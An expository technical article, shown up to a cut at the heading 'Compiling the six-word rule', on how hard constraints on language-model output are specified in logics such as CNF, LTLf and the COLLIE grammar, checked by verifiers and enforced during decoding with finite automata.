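# Logical constraints on language-model output: how they are written, enforced and scored

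## What it means to constrain a language model's output

A language model is a computer program that continues text from an opening or a request. Current models usually write text that is grammatical and relevant. Constraining the output means adding a rule that the text must also obey. For example, a recipe must mention garlic before steak, a product description must be exactly 50 words long, or a certain term must never appear. Such rules matter most when another program receives the text. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes language models as ordinary software components, used in features where the surrounding system needs text within numeric limits and plausible text is not enough. For example, a form field with room for 200 characters cuts off anything longer.

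### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Its developers fix the vocabulary, the full list of tokens, before training. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives its usual size as on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. From the text so far, the model computes the next-token distribution, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all the probability is on one token after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many after "The story begins with".

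A separate procedure, the decoding method, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the decoding method picks a special token that marks the end. In ordinary use, nobody sets the length of the text beforehand.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive picks gives the probability of the whole text:

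P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A model therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, although it only ever supplies one factor of the product at a time.

The simplest decoding method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It ignores how each choice affects later tokens, and it tends to repeat itself. *How to generate text* (2020), a Hugging Face tutorial, gives the small model GPT-2 an opening about walking a cute dog. With greedy decoding, the model produces a sentence about not being sure of ever walking with the dog, then repeats it.

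Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same request can return different texts. With plain sampling, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates that at least one of them is almost certain to come up over 500 tokens. Everything after it then builds on the mistake. Practical systems therefore adjust the distribution before drawing. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, discards the others and rescales what remains. Enforcing a rule also basically works by deleting tokens and rescaling, but it deletes tokens because they would break the rule, not because they are improbable.

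Beam search extends several partial texts at once. In an example from Hugging Face, the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 after "The". Greedy decoding picks "nice", whose most probable continuation is "woman" at 0.4, so "The nice woman" scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Beam search with a width of two keeps both "The nice" and "The dog" and extends each. The word "has" follows "The dog" with probability 0.9, so "The dog has" scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and beam search picks it. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, because with a width of two it permanently discards any beginning that ranks third or lower at some step, however probable its continuations are.

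Beam search dates back to a 1976 speech recognition system. It suits tasks like translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be bland and repetitive, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned the method by 2026. It still matters here because researchers built many early constraint methods on it. Because beam search holds several partial texts at once, it can keep one that is less probable but closer to satisfying a rule.

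### Hard constraints and soft attributes

A hard constraint is a rule that a finished text either satisfies or breaks, and a program can decide which. Typical constraints concern order (one word before another), position (a given word in the third sentence), length, and strings that must or must not occur. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) assembled 25 types of instructions that a simple deterministic program can check, including a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, and a ban on commas. They contrast these with an instruction to write with a funny tone, which has no clear standard.

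Tone, topic and politeness are soft attributes. No short program can decide them, so human judges or a trained classifier usually do. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) had three crowdworkers rate how "exciting" each story continuation was from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings. An average of 7.4 is informative, but it does not show whether the text met the constraint. Another of their tasks required a continuation of exactly five words, which can be checked by counting them.

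Choosing a scoring program and a cut-off turns a soft attribute into a hard rule, for example by requiring a readability score within a given band. The rule then applies to the score, which may diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* warns that optimising readability alone rewards deleting content from the source text. Ashok and Póczos describe a similar problem in sentiment control, where classifiers trained on film reviews were used to evaluate text of the kind found in chats and news.

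The research literature uses "constraint" loosely. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) distinguishes conditions, which are testable statements about the input, from constraints, which are testable statements about the output. In translation, the source sentence is a condition, present from the start. A requirement that the translation contain a particular technical term is a constraint, which can be tested only once there is a translation. What a method can guarantee also depends on the kind of control. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) handles both keyword rules and attributes such as toxicity, but guarantees satisfaction only for the keyword rules.

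### Specifying, checking and enforcing

Getting text that obeys a hard constraint takes three separate jobs, and each can go wrong independently of the others.

Specifying a constraint means turning an intention into an exact statement. For example, "mention steak" leaves open whether "steaks" or "beef" counts, and "exactly 50 words" leaves open whether "well-known" is one word or two and whether the title is included. *NEUROLOGIC DECODING* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) resolves ambiguity about word choice by listing the acceptable forms and requiring at least one of them, which is a simple logical formula.

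A verifier is a program that checks whether a finished text satisfies a constraint and returns yes or no. Even simple rules have awkward cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, with asterisks around it, a naive string comparison reports a failure. That result is wrong if the user did not care about the asterisks.

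Enforcing a constraint means making the output comply, which takes more than a verifier for finished texts. A required word that is missing from an unfinished text may still appear, but a forbidden word that has already appeared violates the constraint whatever comes next. A program that steers generation has to distinguish these cases at every token. The standard tool for this is an automaton, a simple machine that reads a text from left to right. The program also has to translate between units, because users state rules in words and sentences while the model generates tokens. A ban on "pork", for example, has to cover every way of splitting the word into tokens.

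Even perfect enforcement can't correct a bad specification. Suppose a text must have an exact number of words, and the enforcing program counts "well-known" as two words while the client counts it as one. A text that uses the word once will pass the program's check but be one word short by the client's count.

### Asking and intervening

The common way to impose a rule is to write it into the prompt. This changes the next-token distribution, often greatly. According to *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (Papay and Klinger, 2026), prompting is good enough when the model understands language well, the instruction is easy to follow, and some probability of failure is acceptable. A model may also plan how to meet the rule by reasoning in writing before it answers, which helps with difficult constraints.

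Neither practice guarantees that the output will follow the rule, because the formula that converts a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, any text that breaks the rule therefore has some chance of being generated, however clear the instruction. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling exclude less probable tokens, but a highly probable token can still break the rule.

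Intervening in decoding means running a program after the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and before one is chosen. The designer defines which texts are valid, and the program allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid text. To enforce a ban on "pork", it sets to zero the probability of any token that would complete the word. The model then cannot write the word, even if it would have ignored an instruction to avoid it. In one experiment, Papay and Klinger prompted a small model, TinyLlama, to write a one-sentence story. The decoder made each story include five randomly chosen words that the prompt did not mention.

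To intervene in decoding, a program needs access to the next-token distribution, which a user of a chat window does not have. Forcing words into a sentence can also make it clumsy. Some decoding methods only make compliant texts more likely, so intervention can guarantee compliance but does not always do so.

An approach between asking the model to meet a constraint and intervening in its generation is to generate a text, measure it, and send it back for correction if it fails. Such a system can withhold any text that fails, but it may need many rounds, and one correction can undo another. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* notes that simplifying a passage changes its length, and that shortening it can remove facts.

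### Why fluent text may still break the rule

The training objective gives little reason to expect that a model able to write flawless prose will also write exactly 50 words of it when asked. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that each token in a large body of text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. It does this by minimising a sum over positions, −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), and no term in that sum refers to a word total or any other rule a user might later impose. High probability means that a text is typical, and a text of 49 words can be as typical as one of 50.

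The beam search example shows that finding probable text can conflict with satisfying a constraint. Suppose the text must contain "woman". Beam search returns the more probable text, "The dog has", which breaks the rule. Greedy decoding returns "The nice woman", which has a probability of 0.20 and satisfies the rule only by chance.

Length is harder to constrain because it is a property of the whole text. Finding the probability that a model stops at exactly 50 tokens would require adding up the probabilities of all texts of that length, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10²³⁵ of them. A shortcut for the exact sum is unlikely to exist in general, because *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the computation is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A developer also cannot simply add a penalty for wrong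 length to ordinary next-token training, which makes tiny adjustments to the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. As *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) explains, a tiny adjustment shifts probabilities smoothly but almost never changes a count of tokens, so the penalty provides no information about which way to adjust the parameters.

Lu and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-2, after further training on hundreds of thousands of recipes, still added ingredients that were not on the list it was given. Ten times as much training data improved constraint satisfaction only modestly.

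Next-token training can produce a model that takes account of more than the next token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles text wrapped at a fixed line width. To predict where a line breaks, a model must track how many characters the line already holds. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps such a count, compares it with the line width to estimate the room left, and checks whether the next word fits. When the researchers altered the count, the line breaks moved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same model also plans further ahead. Asked to follow a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model has the word "rabbit" active internally before it begins the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending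 in "habit".

So a model trained to predict single tokens can learn to count and plan when this helps it predict the training text. Fixed-width text, such as source code and old emails, is common in that material, but texts that announce an exact word total and then meet it are presumably much rarer. The prompt also matters a lot. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hit an exact requested length 1.9% of the time when asked plainly and 94.2% when the prompt had it write a countdown as it went. The countdown puts the remaining length in the text, so each next-token distribution can depend on it directly.

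### From control codes to plain requests

Research on control began with two separate aims, to make particular words appear and to steer broad attributes of the text. For the first, Anderson and colleagues, and independently Hokamp and Liu, modified beam search in 2017 to enforce lists of required words. For the second, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on texts that each began with a control code, such as Horror or Reviews. The same opening, "A knife", then continued as a horror story under one code and a favourable product review under the other. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) also steered text by topic and sentiment. In 2020 Lu and colleagues extended the required-word methods to logical formulas that combine required and forbidden words with AND, OR and NOT. Developers later trained models to follow requests in ordinary language, which is called instruction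 tuning, and users began simply to ask for the output they wanted. In 2024 Ashok and Póczos found that prompting these models beat the dedicated control methods they tested on most tasks and matched human writers on most stylistic tasks. It did worse than people on structural tasks, such as writing an exact number of words, which people get right nearly every time.

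## Writing constraints as logical formulas

*ChopChop* (2025) defines a constraint on text as a true-or-false test that accepts some set of strings. *IMPROMPT* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) treats two constraints as equivalent when exactly the same strings satisfy both. A user can therefore write one rule in several notations without changing which strings it accepts. The notations differ in which rules they can express and in how easily a reader can check the formula against what the user wanted.

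### From an occurrence test to a formula

The simplest useful notation starts from a single predicate, a test that is true or false of a text. Lu and colleagues write D(a, y) for "phrase a occurs in text y" and define it by position:

D(a, y) is true when ∃i (yᵢ yᵢ₊₁ … yᵢ₊ₘ₋₁ = a)

Here ∃ means "there exists", i is a position in the text, and m is the length of the phrase. If y is "add soy sauce slowly", D(soy sauce, y) is true because the phrase starts at position 2.

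A literal is such a test or its negation, ¬D. A clause joins literals with OR (∨), and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with AND (∧). Suppose a recipe must mention garlic, must refer to its steak as either "steak" or "beef", and must leave out pork. With y omitted, the formula is:

D(garlic) ∧ (D(steak) ∨ D(beef)) ∧ ¬D(pork)

Each clause is a separate demand, and one true literal is enough to meet it.

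CNF looks restrictive, but every combination of AND, OR and NOT has an equivalent in it. The rule "if the recipe mentions steak, it must mention garlic" becomes ¬D(steak) ∨ D(garlic), which is false only for a text with steak and no garlic. A choice between pairs takes more room. "Either soy sauce and ginger, or butter and thyme" turns into four clauses, each taking one ingredient from each pair:

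(soy ∨ butter) ∧ (soy ∨ thyme) ∧ (ginger ∨ butter) ∧ (ginger ∨ thyme)

With ten alternative pairs, the same expansion produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses.

### What quantifiers add

The formulas that Lu and colleagues' method accepts are propositional, although they call their constraints "predicate logic". Propositional logic only combines whole statements with AND, OR and NOT. Predicate logic, also called first-order logic, adds variables and the quantifiers ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"). In their method, the quantifier over positions is built into D, and users cannot change it. Lu and colleagues do write ∀ and ∃ to require every concept on a list in at least one of its inflected forms, but both symbols range over lists that exist before generation starts. The formula is therefore equivalent to an AND of ORs, which they write out in a footnote.

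Other work uses the label in the same way. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation*, give this example of a "predicate logic" constraint:

InSen(apple, 2) ∧ SenLen(2, 15) ∧ (InSen(orange, 6) ∨ InSen(oranges, 6))

One formula requires "apple" in the second sentence, 15 words in that sentence, and "orange" or "oranges" in the sixth. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction as a first-order formula whose predicates are entire constraints, such as "the paragraph contains this keyword". Both formulas combine ready-made tests, which works well as long as somebody has already programmed the test that the user needs.

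With quantifiers, a user can build new tests. Let dog(i) mean that the word at position i is "dog". Then "dog" comes somewhere before "ball" when:

∃i ∃j (i < j ∧ dog(i) ∧ ball(j))

No combination of occurrence tests can replace this formula for texts of every length. Suppose the tests look for phrases of at most k words. One text has "dog" before "ball", with k copies of "the" before, between and after them, and a second text has the two words swapped. Both texts contain exactly the same phrases of up to k words, so every test has the same result on both, although only one has the right order.

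Quantifiers can also range over sentences. D(dog) ∧ D(ball) is true if both words appear anywhere in the text, even pages apart, whereas "there exists a sentence s that contains both" requires them to be in the same sentence. "For all sentences s, s contains 'dog'" requires the word in every sentence, however many there are.

If the length is fixed in advance, quantifiers are convenient but not necessary. A six-word text has 15 pairs of positions with i < j, so the ordering rule can be written as an OR of 15 cases. The resulting formula is propositional, but it is longer than the quantified one and applies only to six-word texts.

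### Counts and positions in the COLLIE grammar

Many practical rules concern numbers and places. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, built a small language for them, based on the observation that such rules usually fix either how often something occurs or what stands at a certain place. Slightly simplified, its grammar has four lines, in which a vertical bar separates alternatives:

```
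S → (level(ξ) = ℓ) ∧ M
M → C | C ∧ M | C ∨ M
C → count(T, ℓ, v or ℓ′) ⊕ n | pos(T, ℓ, n) ∘ v
T → ξ | pos(T, ℓ, n)
```

A specification S consists of the kind of text to generate, ξ, and a combination M of basic constraints C. The levels ℓ are character, word, sentence, paragraph and passage. ⊕ stands for =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥, and ∘ stands for = or ≠. v is a string and n is a whole number.

The third argument of a count constraint can be a string or a level of text, such as the sentence. If it is a string, the constraint counts how often the string occurs, so count(T, word, 'happy') ≤ 3 allows "happy" at most three times. If it is a level, the constraint applies to every unit at that level, so count(T, char, sentence) = 50 requires each sentence to have exactly 50 characters. The grammar has no NOT operator, but a constraint can ban something by setting its count to zero.

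A position constraint picks out one unit and compares it with a string, as in pos(T, word, 3) = 'happy'. Negative numbers count from the end, so pos(T, char, −1) is the last character. Positions can also be nested, as in pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1), which is the last sentence of the third paragraph.

Yao and colleagues used the grammar to define 13 constraint structures, which are templates whose words and numbers can vary. Three of them look like this with sample values filled in:

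| Instruction | Formula |
|---|---|
| A paragraph of at least 4 sentences, without "the", "and" or "of" | count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) ≥ 4 ∧ count(ξ, word, 'the') = 0 ∧ count(ξ, word, 'and') = 0 ∧ count(ξ, word, 'of') = 0 |
| A paragraph of 2 sentences that end in "math" and "rock" respectively | count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 2 ∧ pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 1), word, −1) = 'math' ∧ pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, −1) = 'rock' |
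| A sentence of at least 20 words, each with less than six characters | count(ξ, word, sentence) ≥ 20 ∧ count(ξ, char, word) ≤ 6 |

The formula in the last row is wrong because it accepts "garden", a six-letter word that the English instruction forbids. It should have < 6.

COLLIE has no general quantifier. Its count over "each word" has a built-in "for all", but positions must be definite numbers. A formula requiring every sentence in a paragraph to begin with "soft" must therefore specify the first word of sentence 1, the first word of sentence 2, and so on. The requirement that "dog" come before "ball" cannot be written directly either, because neither word has a fixed position.

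### Order in LTLf

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses order without naming positions. Computer scientists first used it to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out what LTLf, the version for finite sequences, can express. When LTLf is applied to text, each word is one step in time, and the proposition *dog* is true at the steps where the word is "dog". *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) defines its propositions over words in this way, so the formula stays the same however a model's vocabulary splits those words into tokens.

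Two operators carry the logic:

- X φ ("next") is true at a position if there is a following position and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a position if ψ is true there or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from the current one up to that point.

F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ. A text satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the text's first word.

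The formula ¬ball U dog is true for "the dog chased a ball", because the first word is not "ball" and the second is "dog". It is false for "a ball hit the dog", because "ball" comes before "dog". *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of rule with a factory that must not package a product until someone has inspected it.

The "next" operator, X, can also mark the end of a text. X true holds at every word except the last, so De Giacomo and Vardi define Last as ¬X true. A text has exactly six words when X X X X X Last holds at the first word. X can also express a two-word phrase: F(soy ∧ X sauce) holds when "soy sauce" appears somewhere in the text.

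Some formulas require less of a finite text than of an infinite sequence. On an infinite sequence, G F ball requires "ball" to keep recurring. On a finite text, it requires only that the last word be "ball", because "eventually" covers the present position and all later ones, so a final "ball" satisfies it at every position. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F G ball, "from some point on, always ball", is equivalent to G F ball on finite texts.

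Redundancy is easy to introduce as well. Collura and colleagues require both "cat" and "politician" before the end-of-text marker, eos, with this formula:

(¬eos U cat) ∧ F cat ∧ (¬eos U politician) ∧ F politician ∧ F eos

"Until" already requires its right-hand side to occur, so F cat and F politician are redundant. The formula also allows the two words in either order. Requiring "cat" to come before "politician" would need F(cat ∧ F politician).

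### Which rules each logic can express

LTLf and first-order logic look different, but De Giacomo and Vardi explain that they express exactly the same rules about finite sequences. One direction is a mechanical translation. At position x, the formula φ U ψ becomes:

∃y (x ≤ y ≤ last ∧ ψ(y) ∧ ∀z (x ≤ z < y → φ(z)))

An older theorem supplies the other direction, provided that the first-order formulas use only the order of positions and which word stands at each.

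The same rules can be written a third way, as star-free regular expressions. An ordinary regular expression is a pattern built from words using sequence, choice and the star, which means "repeat any number of times". A star-free expression uses the complement, "every text that does not match", instead of the star. It can still describe "cat never occurs", as the complement of "anything, then cat, then anything", where "anything" is the complement of a pattern that matches no text.

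No first-order formula can express "The text has an even number of words", although a simple regular expression can, by repeating a pattern that matches any two words. A first-order formula of fixed size gives the same result for a long enough run of one repeated word as for a run one word longer, but one of those runs has an even number of words and the other an odd number.

Monadic second-order logic (MSO) can express the rule because it also has quantifiers over sets of positions. A text of at least one word has even length when there is a set X that contains the first position, contains every second position after it, and leaves out the last:

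∃X (X(first) ∧ ¬X(last) ∧ ∀i (i < last → (X(i) ↔ ¬X(i+1))))

MSO expresses exactly the regular languages, which are the sets of texts that regular expressions can describe and automata with finitely many states can recognise. First-order logic cannot express even length in general, but it can describe some sets of texts that always have an even number of words. One example is the set of texts that strictly alternate "dog ball dog ball" and end in "ball". The formula requires the text to start with "dog", end with "ball", and have each word differ from its neighbour. Every "dog" is then followed by its own "ball", so the formula doesn't need to track parity separately.

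MSO also cannot express "as many dogs as balls" when texts can be any length. Suppose an automaton with n states could check this constraint. There are n + 1 texts made of 0 to n repetitions of "dog", so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state. If we add to both as many copies of "ball" as the shorter one has of "dog", only the shorter text is balanced, but the automaton must accept both or reject both.

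A verifier with two counters can easily check this rule. The rule is still a hard constraint, but no finite automaton can check it. Setting a maximum length removes this difficulty, at least in principle, because a fixed vocabulary then allows only finitely many texts, and a formula could list the acceptable ones.

How easily a language expresses a constraint is separate from which constraints it can express. "Exactly 50 words" needs 49 nested "next" operators in LTLf, while COLLIE expresses a 50-word sentence as count(ξ, word, sentence) = 50. But COLLIE compares counts only with fixed numbers, so it cannot express "the length is even" or "two counts are equal" for texts of any length. De Giacomo and Vardi propose LDLf, which extends LTLf to all regular languages by allowing regular expressions inside formulas.

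### A six-word rule and its ambiguities

A small rule can serve as a running example: write exactly six words, in which "dog" occurs and "ball" occurs later, and "cat" never occurs. In LTLf it has one part for each demand:

(X X X X X Last) ∧ F(dog ∧ F ball) ∧ G ¬cat

"The dog chased a red ball" satisfies the formula. The formula is exact only once someone has defined what counts as a word and when a word counts as "dog".

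Hyphens can affect whether a required word occurs, just as they can affect the length of a text with "well-known". "A dog fetched the tennis-ball" passes if the program splits words at hyphens. If it splits only at spaces, the text has five words and no "ball", so it fails both the length and required-word constraints. A COLLIE instruction that requests an 82-character sentence avoids a similar ambiguity by specifying that whitespace counts.

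A formula that requires the word "dog" also excludes its inflections, so "Two dogs chased a red ball" does not satisfy it. Papay and Klinger note that in CommonGen, a set of tasks that ask for sentences containing given concepts, "run", "ran", "runs" and "running" all satisfy the verb "run". Replacing dog with dog ∨ dogs makes the formula accept the plural too.

A case-sensitive program can reject a sentence that contains a required word, or accept one that contains a banned word, if that word is capitalized. For example, a program that requires "dog" and bans "cat" rejects "Dog chases ball across wet grass" because the sentence has no lower-case "dog". It accepts "Cat and dog chased the ball" because the ban covers only lower-case "cat".

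The phrase "ball occurs later" also leaves open whether another "ball" may come earlier. Andreoni and colleagues list ordering templates from DECLARE, a catalogue of LTLf patterns for describing business processes. Three of them, combined with the requirement that both words occur, give stricter readings than the formula above:

| Reading | Formula | "Ball lost, dog finds another ball" | "Dog drops ball, second dog barks" |
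|---|---|---|---|
| Some "ball" follows some "dog" | F(dog ∧ F ball) | passes | passes |
| No "ball" comes before the first "dog" (precedence) | (¬ball U dog) ∧ F ball | fails | passes |
| Every "dog" has a later "ball" (response) | F dog ∧ G(dog → F ball) | passes | fails |
| No "dog" follows any "ball" (not succession) | F dog ∧ F ball ∧ G(ball → ¬F dog) | fails | fails |

"The dog chased a red ball" satisfies all four readings, so testing a formula on one obvious example would not show which reading it encodes. The running example uses the reading in the top row, which permits an earlier "ball". It treats a word as any string between spaces after punctuation is removed, ignores capitalization, and counts only the exact forms "dog", "ball" and "cat".

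### Impossible and unnatural rules

A precise formula may have no solutions. If the running example also required "old", "happy", "red", "rubber" and "quickly", seven different words would have to fit into six places. Each requirement can be met on its own, but no text satisfies them all. A program can detect this before generation starts, but no known method is fast on every formula. De Giacomo and Vardi state that deciding whether an LTLf formula has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

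The opposite problem is a formula with too many solutions. "Dog ball ball ball ball ball" satisfies the running example because the formula doesn't require English. Enforcement methods rely on the language model to produce English.

A formula can omit other user wishes in the same way. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Previti, Vandikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a laptop configuration with three rules. Under two of them, a faster processor requires at least 16 GB of memory, and that much memory requires an extended battery. Suppose the user's prompt asks for a standard battery, but the formula doesn't include this request. If the model picks the faster processor first, the rules force the extended battery. The result satisfies the specification but contradicts the request, although a slower processor would have satisfied both.

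Yao and colleagues faced both problems when choosing values for COLLIE's templates. They say that no grammatical two-word sentence begins with "The", though many two-word strings satisfy the formula. A 1,928-word sentence is possible, but hardly anyone would write one.

They solved this by starting from text that people had already written. They sampled 300 documents each from Wikipedia, a news collection and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. A program split the documents into sentences, paragraphs and passages, then extracted values that fitted each template. If a sentence has nine words, for example, "write a sentence with nine words" becomes a task, and the original sentence is a natural answer to it. The values also reflect what is common in real writing. For word-level tasks, they used an English word list instead.

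Bans needed different treatment, because countless words are missing from any sentence and the sentence alone can't be used to tell which would be sensible to ban. Yao and colleagues supplied a short list of candidates, such as "the", "and" and "of", and looked for text that avoided them. The finished dataset has 2,080 tasks. The method guarantees that each task has at least one natural solution, but it cannot guarantee one for a user's rule that comes from a form field or a contract.

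### Banning a string does not ban its meaning

All of these formulas test strings, so a ban on "pork" still allows a recipe to use bacon, ham or "meat from a pig". Enforcing the ban can make these substitutes more likely, because removing "pork" raises the probability of every remaining word, including "bacon". The ban also rules out "This stew contains no pork", even though the stew suits a reader who avoids pork.

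Lists of alternatives help more with required words than with banned ones. If the list of words for steak omits "sirloin", the verifier rejects some good recipes, and a user will probably notice. But when a list of banned words omits "bacon", the verifier passes a text it should have rejected, and nothing alerts the user. Longer lists also cause false alarms, since a ban on "ham" rules out "ham radio". Matching characters instead of whole words makes this worse, because a ban on "cat" then rules out "education". Even a long list misses descriptions that don't name the thing they describe.

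A formula can still include a test of meaning. Su and colleagues use a language model to split an instruction into constraints and write the formula that connects them. The model writes a short program to check each hard constraint, and judges soft attributes, such as tone, directly. A solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, then combines the answers.

With this approach, a formula can join "does not refer to cats" and "has exactly six words" with AND. The AND is exact, but deciding whether a text refers to cats takes judgement. Su and colleagues note that people and models may perceive the same writing differently, so a text can satisfy the formula according to one judge but not another. The language model can also misinterpret the instruction when it writes the formula.

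## Turning a formula into a checker that runs during generation

A verifier for the six-word rule takes a few lines of code. It splits the finished text into words, counts them, checks that "cat" is absent, and looks for a "dog" with a "ball" after it. An unfinished text is harder to judge. "A red ball hit the" has five words and no "cat", so it hasn't broken any part of the rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy the rule because it still needs a "dog" and a later "ball" and has room for only one more word. "My dog chased its own" also has five words, but adding "ball" would satisfy the rule.

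*ChopChop* calls a partial text x completable if some continuation y turns it into a text that satisfies the constraint Φ:

completable(x, Φ) = ∃y Φ(xy)

A verifier evaluates Φ once, on one text, whereas this definition covers every possible continuation. A checker that runs during generation has to track the parts of a rule together, because checking them separately can miss conflicts between them. For example, "A red ball hit the" is completable under the length rule alone, the ordering rule alone or the ban alone, but no continuation satisfies all three.

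### Soundness and completeness

*ChopChop* uses the term monitor for a program that accepts or rejects partial texts. A monitor is sound if every partial text it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable partial text. A monitor that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless.

Soundness and completeness also apply to the whole decoding procedure. Constrained decoding is sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint. It is complete if it returns every satisfying text with nonzero probability.

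*ChopChop*'s decoder remains sound even with an unsound monitor, because it runs a verifier on each finished text before returning it. However, an unsound monitor can waste work. The decoder may extend "A red ball hit the", find that nothing fits, and have to back up. A decoder that cannot back up is stuck. Later checks cannot correct the errors of an incomplete monitor, because it rejects partial texts that could have led to valid ones.

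Completeness also depends on how the decoder picks tokens. Greedy decoding produces only one text, so it can't be complete for a rule that many texts satisfy. *ChopChop* proves a weaker property for top-p sampling and top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens. With a complete monitor, either method can still return every valid text it could return without the constraint, with at least the same probability.

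For some constraints, no program can decide whether a partial output can still be completed into a valid one. Type rules in programming languages show why this can be difficult. A type checker would probably reject "1 + myString" because it adds a number to a piece of text, but the model may be about to write "1 + myString.length", which adds two numbers. For type-safe code, *ChopChop* uses a monitor that is complete but not sound. Constraints that an automaton can check are much easier, because the automaton's current state contains everything that matters about the text so far. A program can work out before generation starts which states still allow success.

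### An automaton for a required phrase

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) defines a deterministic finite automaton by five components: a finite set of states Q, a set of symbols Σ (for now, words), a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The automaton accepts a text if reading it from q₀ ends in a state in F.

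Their example requires the phrase "gets cold" and needs three states:

| Current state | After "gets" | After "cold" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no progress (start) | B | A | A |
| B: the last word was "gets" | B | C | A |
| C: phrase found (accepting) | C | C | C |

"The soup gets cold fast" takes the automaton through states A, A, B, C and C, so the automaton accepts the sentence. Once the phrase has appeared, later words can't undo that, so state C leads only to itself.

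Phrases that overlap with themselves need more care. Suppose the phrase is "very very good" and the text is "very very very good". The third "very" is a mismatch, because the next word of the phrase is "good". The automaton should stay where it is, since the last two words are still "very very". If it went back to the start, it would miss the phrase. *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings* (Knuth, Morris and Pratt, 1977) gives the general rule that, after a mismatch, the automaton falls back to the longest beginning of the phrase that matches the end of the text read so far. The position in the phrase contains all the information needed, so the program never rereads earlier text. It finds the fallback positions in advance by matching the phrase against itself, which takes time proportional to the phrase's length. A phrase of m words yields m + 1 states.

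### Alternatives and combinations

Often any of several forms of a word, such as "snow", "snowing" or "snowy", can satisfy a constraint. In *Efficient String Matching*, Aho and Corasick (1975) build one machine that searches for a list of keywords. Keywords with the same beginning share states, and fallback links connect the branches. Their example machine has ten states and reads text letter by letter, looking for "he", "she", "his" and "hers". Given "ushers", it reaches the state for "she" after four letters and reports both "she" and "he". The next letter, r, does not extend "she", so the machine falls back to "he", moves on to "her", and then finds "hers". Adding keywords enlarges the machine, but the bound on its steps depends only on the length of the text.

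A designer can require at least one keyword by sending every match to an accepting state that the machine never leaves, or ban the whole list by sending every match to a dead state.

Logical operators correspond to operations on automata. AND and OR combine two automata into a product automaton, which runs both on the same text and whose states are pairs of their states. A pair is accepting under AND if both its states are accepting, and under OR if at least one is. NOT swaps accepting and non-accepting states, which works because a deterministic automaton with a transition for every word ends in exactly one state after reading any text.

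The earlier recipe formula requires garlic and either steak or beef, and it bans pork. Each of these three conditions becomes a two-state automaton, so their product has eight states. Four of those states are reached only after "pork" appears, and they can merge into one dead state, which leaves five.

Concatenation enforces order by joining one automaton to the end of another. Zhang and colleagues use it to fill gaps in stories, where the surviving fragments must appear in their original order. Concatenation can produce exponentially many states, but they identify a case where it adds none. If the first automaton accepts only when its phrase is complete, and rejects anything longer, its accepting state can serve as the start state of the second. For example, joining an automaton that stops at the first "dog" to one that detects "ball" gives an automaton with three states: no "dog" yet, "dog"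 without a later "ball", and "dog" then "ball".

### Compiling the six-word rule

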